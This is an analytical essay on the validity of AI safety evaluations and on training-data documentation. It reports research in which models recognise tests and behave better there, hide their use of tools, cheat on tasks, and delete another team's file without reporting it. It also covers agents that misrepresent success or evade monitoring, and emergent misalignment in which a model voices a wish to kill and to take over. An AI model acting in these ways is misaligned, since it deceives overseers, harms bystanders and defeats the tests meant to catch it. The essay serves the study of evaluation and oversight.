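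Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, give a better idea of how common the problems are, because they examined the benchmarks themselves. Their 29 reviewers went through 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found weaknesses in how the makers defined the quality they wanted to measure, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, so in the rest a reader could not easily tell a real difference from noise.

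*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on scheming, or misalignment that an AI system conceals. It compares this work with that of researchers who tried to teach language to apes in the 1970s. Those researchers were too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied on striking anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on scheming and recommend more rigorous experiments. Like Raji and colleagues, they object to giving a grand name to a quality that the test has not clearly identified.

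A small chess experiment shows how much this can matter. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to show its "ability to play chess" against a strong program. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. Its developers had trained it to use tools, and the instructions did not forbid them, so this was not clearly cheating. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, it used the engine in none of five attempts. The original test therefore partly measured how the model interpreted an ambiguous instruction. But the ambiguity does not explain why, in the first 20 attempts, the model never disclosed in its final answer that it had used the engine.

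### When the model suspects a test

Raji and colleagues did not discuss whether a model might detect that it is being tested, which an image classifier cannot do. A safety test is supposed to show how a model will behave in ordinary use, but current language models often identify a situation as a possible test, and the test is less valid if they behave better as a result. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that is capable of deception and can recognise tests might look harmless in them and act differently after release.

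The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December. In 96 per cent of runs in one of its pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Considering the possibility doesn't show that the model believed it was under evaluation, and even that belief wouldn't show that it changed what it did.

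There is less evidence about behaviour. A forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes adding one line to a task that tempts a model to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the previous version's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This is direct evidence that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort its score, but it comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

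Anthropic has looked for the same effect in its models' internal states. Another forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), discusses the company's published report on Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers need the direction and size of the effect to correct for it.

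Testers also cannot rely on what a model writes to tell whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the policy think tank IAPS, describes AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

Such tests still have value. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the incident. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. These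 controlled reruns partly answer the complaint about anecdotes.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. This seems right, since the model may also mistake real use for a simulation. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model suspects a test. This difference matters in practice because, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

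### A worked example: Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which it cheated. These are some of the scores, which come from the tracker and from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

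| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, uses "cheating" to cover tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. That is harmful, but it may be closer to recklessness than to fooling an examiner. Two models with the same score could therefore have quite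 different faults.

Small differences in the table may mean little, because the 25 scenarios come from only 11 environments and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. If each scenario had a single variant, each model had 125 runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 per cent represents one of them. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to dismiss on these grounds.

Gray Swan's scores put Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 level. But on another test of the same trait, an unfinished benchmark that peralice helps to run, Opus 5.5 cheated roughly 30 per cent of the time and Fable 5.2 roughly 10 per cent. The tasks differ, so both results may be correct. If they are, neither percentage is a rate of cheating that holds across tasks.

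The scores also leave out how serious each act was and whether the model suspected a test. They depend on spotting the cheating, and Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at this. AISI treats the cheating rates from its own tests as lower bounds for a similar reason. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios resemble the work they would give an agent.

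Studies of real use can fill part of the gap. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2 per cent of sessions an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2 per cent an agent seriously evaded monitoring. These figures can't be compared with Gray Swan's because the tasks and definitions differ, but they show that such behaviour happens outside tests.

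Gray Swan files its cheating benchmark under "loss of control", one of its four catastrophic risks. Cawley (2026) quotes the reasoning in its headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research that gives this some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to worse kinds of misbehaviour. But that result doesn't establish how much danger a score of 8 per cent represents. The tracker supports the more modest claim that some models cheated far more often than others in these scenarios. A company choosing an agent for similar work therefore has good reason to avoid the models at the bottom of the table, but it can't assume that Fable 5.2 will cheat on 4.1 per cent of the company's tasks or that GPT-6.2 Astra is safe to leave unsupervised.

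### Who decides what to measure

Safety testers mostly respond to such problems by trying to measure the model better. Efroni, for example, builds detectable opportunities to cheat into the tasks, so that software can identify cheating without relying on a judge's opinion. Raji and colleagues would have little objection to this. They recommend replacing general benchmarks with audits, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and close analysis of errors. Safety testers already use versions of all three.

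But Denton and colleagues also ask who chose what to measure. Gray Swan's researchers write its benchmarks, and the company lists loss of control among catastrophic risks and bias among general ones. A more accurate cheating score would not show whether those priorities are right, or for whom. In the study by Ungless and colleagues, by contrast, trans and nonbinary people helped decide which chatbot behaviours were worth testing.

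Denton's approach also means studying where people use a system. A safety tester wants to know how often the agent that deleted the file would do it again. A researcher following Denton's approach would also visit the teams that share the storage and ask whether they could have noticed the loss, recovered the file or refused to give an agent access.

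## Do both approaches need better records of training data?

Data documentation is a written record of a dataset's purpose, sources, labelling, contents and limits. *Data and its (dis)contents* gives an example of how a small choice in labelling can change a dataset. Researchers rebuilt ImageNet by following its published method, even using photographs from the same period, but their dataset was noticeably different. Most of the difference came from how they combined several annotators' answers into one label, and changing the number of annotators who had to agree produced a very different collection of images.

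Denton and their colleagues want such records so that outsiders can see and contest choices like this one. Safety researchers want them for a more recent reason, which is that a few thousand training examples can change how a model behaves on subjects that don't appear in the examples.

### What the records ask

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with one describing its properties and recommended uses. They wrote questions for each stage of a dataset's life, from its purpose to its maintenance. They want people rather than software to answer, because they hope that thinking about the questions will change how people build the dataset. They also warn that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains or establish construct validity.

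Denton helped to write two further schemes. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) argues that people should build datasets as engineers build software, with a separate document, with a named owner, for each of five stages. It also argues that a team should treat its data as "guilty until proven innocent". Parts of this scheme already look like safety work. For example, testers look for ways a malicious outsider could use the dataset, and maintainers plan for data poisoning, in which somebody tampers with the examples.

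*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) focuses on annotators, whom dataset developers often treat as interchangeable. It cites a project that labelled Twitter images to detect paths to violence among young people in Chicago gangs. Annotators with ties to the community gave significantly different labels from trained graduate students in social work. The paper also reports that the median crowdworker earned about $2 an hour, and that 94 per cent had done work that a client rejected or didn't pay for.

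These are sample questions from the three schemes, slightly reworded:

| Scheme | Stage | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Motivation | Why did the makers create the dataset, and who funded it? |
| Datasheets | Collection | Did the people in the data consent, and can they revoke their consent? |
| Accountability documents | Requirements | Who needs the data, and do they need data at all? |
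| Accountability documents | Design | Why won't an existing dataset do? |
| Accountability documents | Implementation | What unforeseen problems arose? |
| Accountability documents | Testing | Is the dataset safe to use? |
| Accountability documents | Maintenance | How will the owners fix errors? |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Task | What risks did annotators face, and did they know beforehand? |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Annotators | Do they include people whom a model trained on the data may affect? |
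| CrowdWorkSheets | Platform | How much did annotators earn? |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Release | Can annotators withdraw their data later? |

### How a few bad examples can spoil a model

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, that is, they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised dataset, in this case insecure computer code. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that it was willing to kill people and wished to take over the world. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers.

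Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models that anyone can download, using 240 unfinished sentences. They compared versions of each model trained on insecure and secure code, to separate the effect of the bad examples from that of fine-tuning itself. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship when trained on secure code, but about making the person beg for their life at gunpoint when trained on insecure code.

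The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the other 12 models showed it in both of their training runs, and those two models were very large. The models had learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs where the problem appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the performance on the task. So even with a perfect description of the insecure code, a developer could not have predicted which models would become misaligned. The developer would also have needed to record the model's size and how long the training lasted, which a datasheet doesn't cover.

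Nobody has settled why the effect spreads so far. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three kinds of explanation: fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona already latent in the model, the model picks up the intent the examples imply, or something in the training process is responsible. If the second explanation is right, training on the same code might do no harm if the prompts ask for it as a classroom example. A useful record would then have to include the examples' context as well as their contents.

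Cleaning the rest of the data may not help either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Tice and colleagues that varied the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Models from all four versions became broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the version that had behaved best beforehand.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

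Filtering has worked better against dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text about risky biology before training would keep that knowledge out of a model. Filtering matters most for open-weight models because anyone can download and retrain them, and the developer can't recall the copies.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which came to about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The stricter version removed everything it flagged. In the milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and cleared nearly half of them.

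The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On biology questions used as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, they did no better than chance when they couldn't see a list of possible answers. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over ten times as much as the earlier safeguards the team tested.

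These were small models, and knowing the answers to such questions is far from enough to make a weapon. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when given a document that contained it. O'Brien and colleagues also note that filtering toxic text has not reliably stopped models from producing it. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but not for general tendencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. If so, filtering protects better against misuse than against misalignment.

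O'Brien and colleagues cite *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey Denton co-wrote, on how hard it is to curate data at this scale. The citation is a small link between Denton's work and a safety paper with authors at the UK AI Security Institute.

### One filter and two sets of records

Suppose that a company applies a similar filter to text from the web and pays annotators to label examples for the classifier. Safety researchers and Denton's schemes would want the company to record different things:

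| | What a safety team would record | What Denton's schemes would add |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which knowledge to remove, and why | Who decided, and whom they consulted |
| Sources | Where the dangerous text came from | Whether the writers consented and can withdraw |
| Labels | How accurately the classifier spots dangerous text | Who labelled the examples, their pay, and the risks to them |
| Removals | How much text went, and what the filter missed | Whose text went, in which languages and about which groups |
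| Testing | Whether the model lacks the knowledge, even after retraining | Whether the model now works worse for some groups |
| Maintenance | When to update the blocklist | How outsiders can challenge a removal |

A single form could record what both approaches need. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few security questions to datasheets, since these already cover some of what a security team needs. Some entries also serve both purposes. For example, if annotators misunderstand their instructions, the resulting filter will be worse and their work will be rejected.

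The company would find the most uncomfortable answers in the "removals" row. O'Brien and colleagues published random samples of what their milder filter removed. The samples include a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that Covid-19 cut short, and a set of French translation exercises that mentions drought monitoring. The team suspects that translation exercises caused errors because the classifier was trained only on English.

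Filters for offensive text can do more damage to particular groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering methods they describe. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also worsened the underrepresentation of groups vulnerable to discrimination. *Data and its (dis)contents* describes one way this could happen. In a dataset for training toxicity detectors, words for queer identities appeared disproportionately often in text labelled toxic. A classifier that learns this association could remove a queer support forum as well as abusive text.

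That evidence is about filters for harmful language, so it doesn't show that a biology filter would have the same effect. But a filter that flags the names of viruses could plausibly remove health advice about HIV, and the company wouldn't know unless it checked what the filter removed.

The two sets of aims conflict over which mistakes to tolerate. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much text so they would miss as little dangerous text as possible. That is reasonable for a safety team if general test scores hold up, but a loss that falls mainly on one group may not show up in average scores. More precise filters would ease this conflict. The classifier in the milder filter already kept many documents from being removed, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents.

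O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the full set of removed documents. That is a sensible precaution for text about pathogens, but it prevents outsiders from counting whose writing is missing. The company could publish totals by language, source and topic, which would give an attacker little help. Counting text by minority writers is harder, because someone would first have to find out or guess who wrote it, which could expose the writers. Díaz and colleagues raise a similar concern about publishing annotators' personal details.

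### Do developers keep these records?

Large AI developers disclose little about their training data. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, it was one of the areas where companies disclosed least, and the average score for openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers made several of the 100 indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The low score for training data is therefore more informative than the drop in the average.

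Secrecy about filters is a problem for safety researchers too. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) criticizes model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models, for the same lack of detail. It reports that one filter was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, while filters in other studies greatly reduced dangerous knowledge. Without knowing how much text each filter removed, researchers can't easily tell why the results differ. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering as developers tend to, by listing broad categories of removed text, such as sexual content and personal information. Readers can see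 from such a list what the developer was trying to remove, but they can't tell what other text the filter removed.

### Are required disclosures candid?

Rules can get people to write something down. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026), which Denton co-wrote, examined papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language technology. Fewer than 10 per cent of papers had a limitations section before the conferences began requiring one in late 2022. The share rose to 97.8 per cent at the first conference with the rule and had reached 100 per cent by late 2025.

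It is less clear that the sections are candid. The researchers used a language model to sort the statements in 16,067 sections, and it agreed with human coders about as well as they agreed with one another. By 2025 a typical section was only 139 words long, although it covered more kinds of limitation than before. In 90 papers from that year, the section stated no limitation outright, and some of these presented a gap only as an idea for future work.

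Thaeprasit and colleagues also found a "soft landing". When authors followed a limitation with a different kind of statement, it was about future work 40.2 per cent of the time, compared with 32.8 per cent if the order were random. Authors also tended to mention strong results just before admitting a weakness. They may be trying to soften bad news, but it is also natural to suggest a fix after describing a problem. The researchers acknowledge that their findings capture "what is said rather than what is true". Testing candour would require comparing the limitations authors report with their papers' actual flaws.

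There is less evidence on whether documentation changes what people do. Hutchinson and colleagues call for more studies of its costs and benefits. Some of the existing evidence is discouraging. *Data and its (dis)contents* describes how the makers of a dataset of surveillance footage from Duke University's campus withdrew it in 2019 after reports that the people filmed had not consented. Researchers went on using copies, much as most developers kept using the uncleaned ImageNet. Since public criticism and a withdrawal did not stop them, a datasheet alone seems unlikely to stop people from using a convenient dataset. It might do more before the release, when the makers can still change their plans.

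### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. They must name the main public datasets, list the web domains they took the most content from, and describe how they removed illegal material. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

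California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to people in the state to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate amount of data, and whether it includes copyrighted work or personal information. It must also state whether the developers cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose.

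Both laws give Denton's approach a starting point, because people can't contest the use of a source they don't know about. But neither law requires its summary to include what annotators earned, whether the people in the data consented, or whose text a filter removed. The summaries also don't have to include a filter's error rate, which a safety researcher would need. They are more useful to copyright holders. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a dispute over training data in which copyright holders are prominent, and its title indicates that companies don't always follow such rules.

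The AI Act also requires developers to keep more detailed technical documentation, including how they selected and filtered their data, and to give it to regulators on request. This works well for dangerous knowledge, because regulators can check a filter without the developer publishing a guide to what it removed. However, many open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk, even though filtering matters most for models that anyone can download. People whose writing was filtered out also have no right to see the documentation.
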